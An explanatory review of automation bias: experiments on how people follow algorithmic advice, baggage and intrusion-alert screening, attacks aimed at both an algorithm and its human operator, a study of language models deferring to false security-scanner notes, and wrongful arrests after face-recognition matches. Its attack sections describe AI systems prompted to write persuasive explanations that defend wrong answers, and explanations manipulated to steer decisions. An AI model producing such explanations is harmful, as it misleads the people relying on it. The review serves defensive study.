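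The rise is better supported than the fall. If *B* is the background score, from 0 to 1, the model adds this amount to the log-odds of switching:

1.289*B* − 1.547*B*²

The expression peaks at *B* = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so the fitted curve only rises over the range where most of them scored. The raw averages peak earlier, near the average score. The 16% is for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the paper's summary table, the same equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Few participants scored near the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

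Switching is also a doubtful measure of automation bias, because it counts people who corrected a mistake on good advice together with people whom bad advice misled. Most people found the task very hard, and the average score in the five practice rounds was 2.65, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Somebody who is guessing has no good reason to keep an answer. The advice was also right only about half the time, however thoroughly the AI had supposedly been tested, and nobody got feedback that would have revealed this.

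In the appendix, Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly in practice and compared their switches from a wrong answer to a right one with their switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches were from wrong to right, as one would expect if they followed advice at random. Among those with the most background, the share was nearly 70%. Knowing about AI may therefore help people tell good advice from bad, even if it has little effect on how often they take it.

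### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time the researchers separated good advice from bad and used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer against the picture.

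Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias, and that people in general are much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Each cadet did five easy rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 easy rounds with advice. The paper reports 516, so its percentages appear to be shares of all these rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong. The advice was wrong in only about half of them, so cadets accepted wrong advice about 8% of the time when they got it, and the public about 18%. The researchers' statistical model, which covers only rounds with wrong advice, gives almost the same figures.

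Applying the same correction to the other result gives an implausible figure. If the advice was right in half of the rounds, cadets rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten, even though they got 77% of the practice rounds right. The scoring is a more likely explanation. The paper defines following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed seems to count as having rejected correct advice. Most of the supposed aversion to algorithms could therefore come from cadets whose first answers were right.

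Wrong advice still misled the public more often than the cadets, and the gap may be even wider than it looks. Wrong advice can only mislead someone who was right to begin with, and the cadets were right more often, so they had more chances to be misled. If practice scores are a fair guide, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer about one time in ten and the public about one time in three.

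It is much less clear that military education caused the gap. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, which means many of their right answers were lucky guesses, and they had little reason to defend those. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, in nine countries, while the cadets took it in 2025, after much more public discussion of AI. Only 20 cadet answers in total counted as automation bias, which is a small number to base a conclusion on.

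The cadets paid more attention than the young public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when told that it had gone through extensive testing and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing, while the young public switched about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-placed trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had heard, but the description misled them about the adviser's accuracy, since both versions were right about half the time. Relying on claims about testing is safe only when those claims are reliable.

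### Rare threats and false alarms at the X-ray machine

Airport screeners check X-ray images of bags for dangerous items. Software that marks possible explosives in cabin bags is already in use, and airports were testing similar algorithms for guns and knives when *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* appeared. When the software raises an alarm, the screener decides how to respond.

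Dangerous objects are very rare, and people are worse at finding rare things even without any software. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They become more reluctant to report a target, which also reduces false alarms, and they decide more quickly that an image is clear. In eye-tracking studies, they look at fewer of the objects in each image. Many airports project stored pictures of weapons onto images of real bags, partly so that screeners see threats more often.

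Threats remain rare even when screeners have an automated alarm. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave people doing a laboratory screening task an automated aid that was 85% reliable. Suppose that such an aid catches 85% of threats and stays silent on 85% of harmless bags, and that 2% of bags contain a threat. In 1,000 bags, the results would be as follows.

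| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bags with a threat | 17 | 3 |
| 980 harmless bags | 147 | 833 |

Only 17 of the 164 alarms are real, about one in ten. If half the bags contained a threat, 85% of the alarms from an equally accurate aid would be real. At actual checkpoints, threats are far rarer than 2%. If one bag in 10,000 contained a threat, only about one alarm in 1,800 would be real, and a screener could easily check a thousand alarms in a row without finding a threat.

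People learn to ignore alerts after repeated false alarms, which is often called the cry wolf effect. Nearly all the alarms that baggage screeners see are false. Each time a screener opens a flagged bag and finds only a laptop and a bottle of shampoo, a careful search seems a little less worthwhile at the next alarm. This can happen even to diligent, well-trained screeners. They are usually right to expect a false alarm, and that expectation becomes dangerous only when they stop looking.

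Screeners can also learn to rely too much on the same aid when it gives no alarm, because all but three of the 836 bags without an alarm are harmless. A screener who learns this will search those bags less thoroughly and miss the three threats that the software missed. So people can neglect an aid's alarms and over-rely on the absence of an alarm during the same shift, and a single question about how much they trust the aid would not reveal this.

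By contrast, nearly all of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition alerts are true. An officer there would learn to believe alerts, while a screener with a decent aid would learn to dismiss them, and both could be responding reasonably to what they had seen. A published accuracy figure doesn't predict which habit will form, because the habit depends on the share of alerts that are true, which depends on how rare the targets are.

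Time pressure makes it harder to search a bag properly, regardless of what the aid does. Rieger and colleagues gave people either 5 or 10 seconds per image and made them uncover it piece by piece with a mouse, so that the researchers could record how much of the bag they had inspected before deciding. This helps distinguish screeners who missed a knife because they never looked at that part of the bag from those who looked straight at the knife but believed the aid instead. More time could reduce the first kind of miss but probably wouldn't help much with the second.

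### Analysts who review intrusion alerts

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for intrusions. Its analysts are in much the same position as baggage screeners, because software raises the alerts and nearly all the activity it monitors is harmless. An analyst who has closed a hundred alerts about employees logging in from abroad will probably close the next one quickly too.

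Analysts can usually check more than a screener can. They can read the logs, look at what else the account did that day, or ring the employee and ask. This makes overreliance easier to establish, since the contrary evidence was often easy to find. These checks also take time. If an alert takes ten minutes to investigate properly and 300 arrive in a day, investigating them all would take 50 hours, so somebody has to decide which ones to skip.

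A traditional alert does little more than raise an alarm, but a language-model assistant can write a paragraph about what happened and why it is probably harmless. Kahn and colleagues note that when such systems are wrong, their answers often look plausible. An incorrect summary of an intrusion could therefore read as fluently as a correct one. Horowitz and Kahn mention models that attribute invented articles to real authors. They also mention that the programming forum Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT because so many contained subtle errors.

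The assistant's explanation might help an analyst catch the mistake, or it might make the mistake more convincing. Selten and colleagues cite one earlier study in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's errors and another in which they persuaded people to follow wrong recommendations. In their own experiment, explanations had little effect on police officers, but these were a sentence or two about where robbers tend to drive, and the officers had no way to check them.

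Probably the most important thing about an explanation is whether the analyst can check it. If the assistant's reason is that the login came from the employee's usual laptop, the analyst can quickly check the log. An explanation that the activity is consistent with normal behaviour gives the analyst nothing specific to look up, so they can only agree or start the investigation from scratch, and a busy analyst will often agree.

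### What makes people defer, and whether expertise helps

As in face matching, it seems to matter little whether the advice comes from a computer or a person. The source made no significant difference to how people judged teachers or how often the cadets switched.

A long record of success matters more. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is a reason for caution about the Dutch result. As Selten and colleagues acknowledge, automation bias has mostly appeared in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, and AI is still new to frontline policing. Officers who have worked with a reliable system for a decade might give up their hunches much more easily than the officers in the experiment, who had no such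 experience.

Expertise partly protects people from overreliance, depending on what they are expert in. There is reasonable evidence that skill at the task itself helps. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The skilled group could judge the picture themselves and were more selective about advice, switching about 20% of the time when told the AI was well tested and 16% when told it wasn't. People who had done badly in practice were less able to judge the picture and had to rely more on the advice, so they switched about equally often either way.

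Knowing about AI seems to be a weaker defence against overreliance, since the people who knew most about it were about as prone to overreliance as those who knew least. Attitudes may also matter. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while comparable members of the public agreed. The cadets were also more worried about AI's dangers but more enthusiastic about its benefits, so people can apparently have a healthy suspicion of AI without disliking it.

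Professional experience is the hardest factor to assess, because it improves people's judgement and also makes them more confident in it. An officer who knows how robbers escape is right to be wary of software that sends him the other way. But experience also produces hunches that are familiar without being accurate, and the officer can't easily tell them from sound ones. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own.

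## Attacks aimed at the operator and the algorithm together

In the experiments so far, the algorithm's mistakes came from chance or from researchers, who had nothing to gain if anyone believed them. A smuggler with a false identity needs the software to make one particular mistake and the officer to accept it. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on attacks mostly considers only the software, and they call an attack that fools only the AI model "only halfway successful".

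### When an opponent chooses the cases

The earlier formula for planted results works here too, with new letters: *a* is the chance that the algorithm gives a wrong output under attack, and *r* is the chance that the operator accepts it. The attack then succeeds with probability

*a* × *r*

Suppose a border guard working alone misses 20% of impostors, and her agency gives her an algorithm that misses 1%. When the algorithm clears an impostor, she accepts the result 90% of the time, and when it flags one, she never overrules it. Together they miss 0.9% of impostors (1% × 90%), so she has good reason to rely on the algorithm.

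Now suppose some impostors find a way to make the algorithm miss them 60% of the time. The guard's screen looks the same as before, so she still misses 90% of the impostors that the algorithm misses. Together they miss 60% × 90%, or 54%, of these impostors, whereas she would miss only 20% working alone.

The guard's reliance was sensible for an algorithm that catches 99% of impostors. But that rate was measured on the impostors in a test, and it may not hold for someone who has studied the system. Relying on a system as much as its average accuracy justifies is therefore unsafe when an opponent can choose the cases it faces.

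An impostor who uses the attack gets through more than half the time from the first day, but the agency's statistics might not reveal the problem. If one impostor in a hundred uses it, the guard and algorithm together still miss only about 1.4% of all impostors. They do worse than the unaided guard only once about 36% of impostors use the attack.

The example makes two assumptions that matter later. One is that the attack fools only the algorithm, so that the guard alone would still catch 80% of the attackers. The other is that she never overrules a correct alarm. If she dismissed a share *o* of correct alarms, the pair would miss

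*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *o*

If *o* is 30%, the miss rate under attack rises from 54% to 66%. A baggage screener who has opened hundreds of harmless bags could easily have an *o* that high.

### Four things an attacker might want

The most obvious aim is to be cleared, whether the attacker is an impostor or an intruder who hopes a login will look routine. This aim suits attackers because success leaves little trace. No alarm sounds, and the operator may never learn of the mistake.

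An attacker may also try to get someone else flagged, either to harm that person or to draw officers away. Officers are more likely to scrutinize a false alarm than a false clearance, because an alarm gives them a person to question and perhaps an alibi to check. But they will tend to believe a false alarm when nearly all alerts are true, and even someone they stop and later release has been harmed.

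An attacker can also flood operators with alerts. Suppose a security team can properly investigate 50 alerts a day and receives 300. If it chooses among them at random, it has a one in six chance of investigating a real intrusion. If the attacker raises the total to 3,000, the chance falls to one in 60, even if the team recognizes every false alert it investigates. A team that ranks its alerts well would do better, but it would then depend on the ranking.

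Finally, an attacker might try to destroy trust in a good system. If the guard in the example stopped trusting her algorithm and went back to working alone, she would miss 20% of ordinary impostors instead of 0.9%. This would also help impostors who didn't know about the attack.

An attacker who wants to be cleared, or to get someone else flagged, needs the operator to accept a wrong output, so *a* × *r* describes both attacks directly. Flooding and discrediting work by making operators ignore correct output, which raises *o*. Training that makes operators more suspicious should lower *r*, but it could also lead them to ignore more correct output, which helps an attacker who uses flooding or discrediting.

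### Making people distrust a good system

*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it matters which cases an attacker tampers with. In the study, 225 online workers in the United States sorted pictures of birds into nine species with help from an AI model that had been 96% accurate in testing. For each picture, the workers gave an answer, saw the model's answer, and then gave a final answer.

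The researchers altered five of the first 16 pictures so that the model would get them wrong. For some participants, they chose the five at random. For others, they chose birds that people tend to feel sure about, judging this by how strongly 179 earlier volunteers had agreed. They also varied whether the model gave a random wrong species or the one it rated least similar to the bird. Everyone then saw the same ten unaltered pictures, which the model got right.

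People who had watched the model fail on easy birds agreed with it less often on the last ten pictures. The difference was statistically significant but small, as the choice of pictures explained about 2% of the variation in agreement. The choice of pictures also explained 1.5% of the variation in trust ratings, but that effect was not quite significant. Whether the model's answers were slightly or badly wrong made no clear difference.

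This is weak evidence for a plausible claim. Every group experienced attacks, so the experiment can't show how much the attacks reduced trust compared with no attack. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because the model was right about all ten final pictures and anyone who could identify the birds would agree with it whether they trusted it or not. A better measure is how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it, and the groups did not differ significantly on that measure.

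If the effect is real, absurd errors may be the ones that put people off a good system, yet police staff may not bother to report them. A force would want to know if a face search returned a plausible but wrong man, because that is dangerous. An absurd match does no direct harm because nobody believes it. Lu and colleagues suggest giving extra protection to cases that operators find easy, or planting decoys among them to detect tampering.

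They also built a program that estimates an operator's trust from past decisions and judges whether another attack would be worth its cost. When attacks had a moderate cost, the program worked better for a simulated attacker than simpler strategies did. But in the main test, the simulated operators followed the same kind of model that the program used to predict them, which gave it a considerable advantage. The attacker could also see whether the operator accepted each recommendation, which few outsiders could do at a passport desk.

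### How trust falls and recovers

People who see a system fail may trust it again after a run of good results. Fan and colleagues simulated this with ten decisions in a row. Their operator has a reliance score that goes up after good experiences and down after bad ones. The operator accepts the AI's answer while the score is above a threshold and decides alone when it is below. Fan and colleagues assumed the AI was right 80% of the time and the operator 90%.

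In this set-up, two attacks did more damage than any other number. With more attacks, the damage levelled off or fell because the operator had stopped listening to the AI. Two attacks far apart did more damage than two in a row because the operator had time to regain trust. Operators who started with a lower threshold for trusting the AI were more vulnerable. No people took part, so these results follow from the rules and numbers the researchers chose.

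One of those choices matters a great deal for security work. The simulated operator is better than the AI, while in face matching the AI is usually much better than the operator. The paper's own formulas show what difference this makes. Consider a single attack that always succeeds, in a series of *n* decisions. If it comes first, the operator loses trust and decides alone from then on, so the overall share of wrong decisions is

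[1 + (*n* − 1) × *h*] ÷ *n*

where *h* is the operator's own error rate. If it comes last, the operator has followed the AI until then, and *h* is replaced by *m*, the AI's ordinary error rate. With ten decisions and the researchers' figures, the early attack produces 19% wrong decisions and the late one 28%.

With the error rates from the border example (20% for the guard and 1% for the algorithm), the early attack produces a total error rate of 28% and the late one about 11%, so the early attack is now the more damaging. When a system is much better than its operator, an early failure does most of its damage by making the operator rely on it less. However, these totals count every wrong decision equally, while a smuggler cares only about the one that lets them through.

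The simulation also assumes that operators find out when the AI makes an error. Fan and colleagues describe attacks as self-limiting because errors reduce operators' trust, which makes them harder to mislead. This seems right for a driver whose car speeds up at a stop sign. It is doubtful at a border, where a guard who lets an impostor through usually won't find out. Her trust would then stay the same, and so would *r*.

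### Explanations that defend a wrong answer

An attacker who can't make the algorithm err more often might still be able to make its errors more convincing. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested this with 205 people from a US university and an online job site. Each person saw 40 exam questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by Llama 3.3, an older language model from Meta. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

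About 65% of the ratings were based on the explanation. In these ratings, wrong answers scored almost as high as right ones. The averages for various groups of ratings were as follows:

| Ratings | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Based on the person's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
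| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

Fan and colleagues say in their abstract that people reported nearly identical trust in both cases, but this is true only of ratings based on the explanation. Across all ratings, trust in wrong answers was about 0.37 points lower. The near-equality may also be partly due to how people sorted themselves. People who spot a wrong answer often do so from their own knowledge and then give that as the reason for their low rating, which leaves the explanation group with more of the people who noticed nothing.

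Even so, the results for medicine and business are worrying, because people there trusted wrong answers more than right ones. They did the same on hard questions, by about 0.2 points. Explanations tended to be most convincing when they had a neutral tone and cited sources or statistics, while flattery and sympathy generally worked less well. An analyst who has learned to distrust pushy messages would therefore get no warning from a calm explanation that cites its sources.

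The experiment measured trust rather than reliance, since people rated answers and never had to act on one. Every wrong answer came with an explanation, so it is unclear how much of the trust the explanations created. Li and Yin (2024) had earlier studied decisions directly in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They modelled how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to steer people's decisions. The decisions moved in the intended direction, and people often did not notice anything odd about the explanations.

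As a defence, Fan and colleagues propose checking every number and citation in an explanation against a trusted source and showing the user which ones passed. They did not test this. It would help most with invented references, and less with an explanation that cites real facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them.

### Photographs that match two people

Some offenders use other people's photographs, but a morph is harder to catch. It is an image blended from two faces, and it usually resembles both people. Many countries let passport applicants supply their own photograph. If a passport office accepts a morph, it issues a genuine passport that both people may be able to use. An officer who inspects the passport's paper and chip will find nothing wrong with them.

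A morph therefore attacks the software and the guard together, which breaks the assumption that the guard alone would still catch 80% of attackers. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Robertson and colleagues in which 28 people compared pairs of photographs without knowing that some were morphs. They accepted 68% of the evenly blended morphs as matches. A guard who did no better would miss 68% of such impostors when working alone, compared with 54% alongside the algorithm in the invented example. Relying on the algorithm would still be better than ignoring it, though she would miss most of these impostors either way.

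Godage and colleagues then tested people who check identities for a living. They made 400 morphs by blending photographs of people of similar age, sex and skin colour, and removed the visible traces by hand. In one test, 469 border guards, passport officers, forensic examiners and other specialists compared a suspect photograph with a trusted one from an automated border gate. In another, 410 specialists judged a single photograph without a second one for comparison, as a passport office might. The participants came from more than 40 countries, and most were government employees.

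The specialists failed to recognise many of the morphs, and they were less accurate than the four detection algorithms the researchers tried. Real checks are probably harder for people, because the participants knew they were looking for morphs, which made up about half of the images in one test and two-thirds in the other. According to *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022), researchers assume that such attacks are rare at borders compared with legitimate crossings, so guards would probably miss more of them, as people do with other rare targets.

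The rarity of morphs is a problem for detection software too, as rarity is in baggage screening. If a detector caught 90% of morphs and wrongly flagged 1% of honest photographs, and one passport in 10,000 contained a morph, only about one alarm in 112 would be real. The comparison between people and software dates from 2022, so it is a poor guide to how well either would detect morphs made with today's image generators.

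It is unclear how much experience helps examiners detect morphs. Godage and colleagues call it a misconception that this ability depends on expertise and experience. *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (2020), a survey of earlier work, reports that skilled and unskilled people both fail badly, but that people who knew about morphs did best and considerable training can help. These findings are compatible if the useful experience is practice with morphs, since an officer could check passports for twenty years without learning that any photo was a morph.

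The better defence is probably to keep morphs out of passports. If staff take the photograph when someone applies, the applicant cannot submit an altered one. Godage and colleagues note that official practice encourages this, although many countries still accept photographs from applicants. Taking photographs at application does nothing about passports already in circulation, but for those, a fresh photograph taken at the gate at least gives the officer something trustworthy to compare.

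### When the one who over-relies is a machine

Language models now interpret the output of security tools, which puts them in the operator's position. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models handle this output. They gave the models short pieces of code with notes from a scanner, a program that examines code without running it, and asked whether the code contained a security flaw. The 16,572 audits covered eleven model configurations from four companies.

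Some of the notes were false. False assurances claimed that the code contained a safety check that was missing, and false alarms claimed that a check was missing when it was there. The models had the code and could have discovered either error by reading it.

The harm came from notes that gave false assurances. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when the notes were true, but 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. Four of seven models tested later lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy in any configuration. The same DeepSeek model even recognised more of the sound code with false alarms (79%) than with true notes (67%), apparently because it searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

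The model's written answers support this account. It disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances, by the same count. Yet when the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually tell that an assurance was wrong, but during an audit it often didn't verify it. Some of the gap arises because showing that a check is absent takes more work than finding one that is present.

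This makes being cleared a more promising aim for an attacker than getting something else flagged. Liu and Gao did not test real attackers, but they describe work by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading descriptions of code changes, refined over repeated attempts, hid 32 of 33 real flaws from automated reviewers. Cruder attempts could backfire by arousing suspicion. Liu and Gao also cite a test by Thornton in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, so the danger probably varies a good deal with the model and method.

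Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. One rewording, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, raised accuracy from 64% to 82% when the assurances were false. On new code, the gain shrank to seven percentage points and was no longer significant. The researchers had picked this rewording because it did best on the first set of code, so the larger gain there may have been partly due to chance.

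Checking each claim in a separate step worked better. When the model then received a list of the claims the code contradicted, its accuracy on new code rose from 54% to 66%, and it did not fall when the notes were true. A model from Alibaba gained only six points, which could have been due to chance.

The study has limits. The researchers invented the false notes, and a real scanner's mistakes may be harder to refute. Nine of the eleven configurations ran without step-by-step reasoning modes, and one of the two that used them was not misled at all. The deference also varied by model and test. On the new code, the DeepSeek model lost only six points to false assurances, a drop that was not significant, while the Alibaba model lost 11 after seeming unaffected in the first test.

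In many workplaces, an analyst reads the model's verdict but never sees the scanner's notes. A false assurance then has to get past both the model and the analyst. If the model repeats 80% of false assurances and the analyst accepts 90% of what the model writes, 72% get through. Neither review adds much unless somebody reads the code, even though an organisation chart would show two layers of review.

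### How security taxonomies classify exploited trust

Security teams use taxonomies, or organised lists of attacks, to decide what to defend against and test for, but research on attacks has given them little information about human factors. Fan and colleagues searched 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on inputs designed to fool AI models and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They filtered papers by keywords and by how closely the abstracts matched set descriptions, so they probably missed some, but even several times as many would be a tiny share.

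Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes a taxonomy in which exploited trust has a place of its own. It covers AI agents, which are systems that can take actions as well as give advice, and divides attacks by what they target:

- intent, where an attacker changes how an agent interprets its instructions;
- evidence, where an attacker shapes the logs, summaries or test results that people rely on;
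- delegation, where an attacker exploits the powers an agent already has;
- human comprehension, where an attacker exploits the limits of the people who supervise it.

The last category includes automation bias, alert overload and approval fatigue, in which a reviewer who has approved many small changes stops reading them. Dykstra says the categories overlap and an attack can use several at once. For instance, a false assurance from a scanner is an attack on evidence that works because nobody checks it. Destroying trust in a good system fits less neatly, since most of his examples of human failure involve too much trust.

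The taxonomy is an argument with illustrative examples. It doesn't count real attacks, so it can't show a security team which category to worry about most. Dykstra's most useful recommendation is to keep evidence separate from the system whose work it supports. If an AI agent writes both a repair and its tests, a reviewer learns less than it seems from seeing the tests pass. British police apply a similar rule to face searches when they look for evidence that does not come from the match.

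Commercial catalogues have also started to list attacks that exploit trust. Promptfoo's *AI Persuasion Trust Attack* (2026) records the misleading explanations from *When AI Persuades* as a vulnerability and names Llama 3.3 70B as the affected model. That format comes from ordinary software flaws, which a product's maker can repair. In this case, the researchers told the model to write persuasive explanations, and the people who believed them might have believed another model just as readily.

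## Cases in which reliance on an algorithm led to harm

Outside the laboratory, a false match usually becomes known only after police have arrested someone and prosecutors have dropped the case. Much of the public record of these arrests comes from lawsuits, which give one side's account.

### A regular customer who lived 300 miles away

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, is suing the city, two officers and the local sheriff on Dillon's behalf. The details of the investigation come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), whose claims about the police are allegations.

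An officer had photographed the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen, and the man's face in the photos was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator sent images to nearby agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a face search. The sergeant reported that the man was "a 93% match on facial features" for Dillon. The 93% was a similarity score, not the probability that the man was Dillon. The ACLU alleges that the sergeant didn't mention how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

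The investigator had several reasons to doubt the match. The restaurant's manager had already told him that the man was a regular customer whom she had seen several times. Dillon told him by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The investigator also asked for records from the county's licence plate readers, which had not picked up either of Dillon's vehicles that day, the day before or the day after.

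The plate search proves little, since Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car, and so does his denial, since guilty people also deny accusations. The manager's remark that the man was a regular is much stronger evidence, because very few people are regulars at a restaurant 300 miles from home. The investigator could have tested it by looking for the man in older footage, which might also have shown whether he had a scar. According to the complaint, the investigator never did this, nor did he ask McDonald's for records of the man's order, which the man had apparently placed online.

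Police showed the manager six photographs, and she wrote that she was 100% sure the man was Dillon. Her identification may only have repeated the algorithm's match, because the algorithm had picked Dillon for looking like the suspect. Nobody showed the girl any photographs. The case then sat untouched for about six months before the investigator applied for a warrant. His application included the 93% figure and the manager's identification. The ACLU alleges that it left out the plate search, Dillon's denial, his address and the fact that the suspect was a regular.

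A sheriff's deputy from Dillon's county arrested him at home in August 2024. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026) describes body-camera video in which Dillon and his wife protest and the deputy replies that it isn't his agency's investigation. By then a judge had signed a warrant based on the match, and the deputy had little reason or opportunity to question the match. Dillon spent the night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later.

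Commenting on the arrest, Jacksonville Beach police said only that the State Attorney's Office decides whether to pursue a warrant. Sheriff T.K. Waters, whose office ran the search, said he would probably kick anyone out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs a face database that Florida agencies share, said that results are never "matches" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong.

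If the allegations are accurate, this is the strong kind of overreliance, because the investigator already had the contrary evidence. The algorithm may not be the only cause, though. Dillon recalls the investigator saying he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced they showed the same man. An investigator might have become just as convinced after getting Dillon's name from an anonymous caller.

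### An 85% match and two witnesses

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park, learned it was stolen and reported the crime. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, the sheriff's office ran surveillance footage through a face search, which flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. He spent 33 days in custody there and another 53 in Jacksonville.

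Prosecutors dropped the case against Richardson in May 2026, after his lawyer gave them timesheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina when the car was sold. Richardson says nobody had contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children because of the arrest.

The sheriff's office told Action News Jax, a local television station, that it was wrong to assume facial recognition had decided the matter. The buyer and his brother had each spent about 30 minutes with the seller, and both picked Richardson from a photo line-up. The State Attorney's Office said the match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause, and the sheriff's office said a judge agreed. Richardson's wife, however, told the station that an officer gave the 85% score as the reason for charging her husband.

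This is harder to call overreliance than Dillon's case. Many detectives would trust two witnesses who had each spent half an hour with the seller, and people do travel to sell stolen cars. But the line-ups had the same weakness as Dillon's, and neither placed Richardson in Florida. His address was a good reason to ask where he had been that day, and a call to his employer would have taken a few minutes.

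Accounts also differ on what the software searched for. The sheriff's office mentions only surveillance footage, while WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reports that a deputy used both the footage and a fake Georgia identity card. If the photograph on the card showed someone other than the seller, even accurate software could not have identified the seller from it.

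In its statement, the sheriff's office described the similarity score as "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". This is close to the misreading that makes the scores dangerous, and the office reports these scores to other police forces. When the station asked what percentage was enough to pursue a lead, the office said it was working on an answer.

### One lead, two police departments

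Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, became a suspect in a series of bank thefts around Fargo, North Dakota, although she says she had never been to the state. Cameras had filmed a woman using fake identity cards at several banks. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were working on a similar case, ran photographs from the fake cards through face search software. The software returned Lipps, whose picture was on social media, as a match.

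West Fargo police passed this lead to Fargo. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, explains that his detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photographs. They therefore thought the software had matched Lipps to the woman at the bank, when it had only matched her to a picture on a fake card the woman carried. Zibolski pointed out that the person using a fake card isn't necessarily the person pictured on it.

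Lipps is suing the city and the detective for $10 million. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she alleges in her complaint that she differed from the woman on camera in build, facial features and tattoos. If so, anyone who compared Lipps with the footage could have seen the differences. Her bank records also showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, but a detective would have had to ask for them.

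Officers arrested her in July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent more than five months in jail, though the match may not explain all of that time. According to her own complaint, she spent part of her time in Tennessee resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. In North Dakota, she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond.

FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* includes a timeline from Fargo police. Lipps, the grandmother, first appeared in a North Dakota court on 31 October, but the detective didn't know she was in the state until 5 December. Her lawyer agreed to an interview on 19 December, and she was free five days later. Some of the harm came from ordinary disorganisation, because a detective who knew where she was could have heard her side five weeks earlier.

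The city has admitted mistakes but denied liability. Zibolski apologised to the community in March 2026, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He also barred his officers from using other departments' face searches. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* summarises the city's answer to the lawsuit. In it, the city acknowledges that it had no written policy on facial recognition and gave its officers no training in it. But it denies that the detective treated the result as a positive identification, and maintains that investigators also used other methods. The city asked the court to dismiss the case in December 2026, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

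Prosecutors dismissed the charges against the Tennessee woman but can file them again. One of her lawyers said the police have never formally cleared her (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

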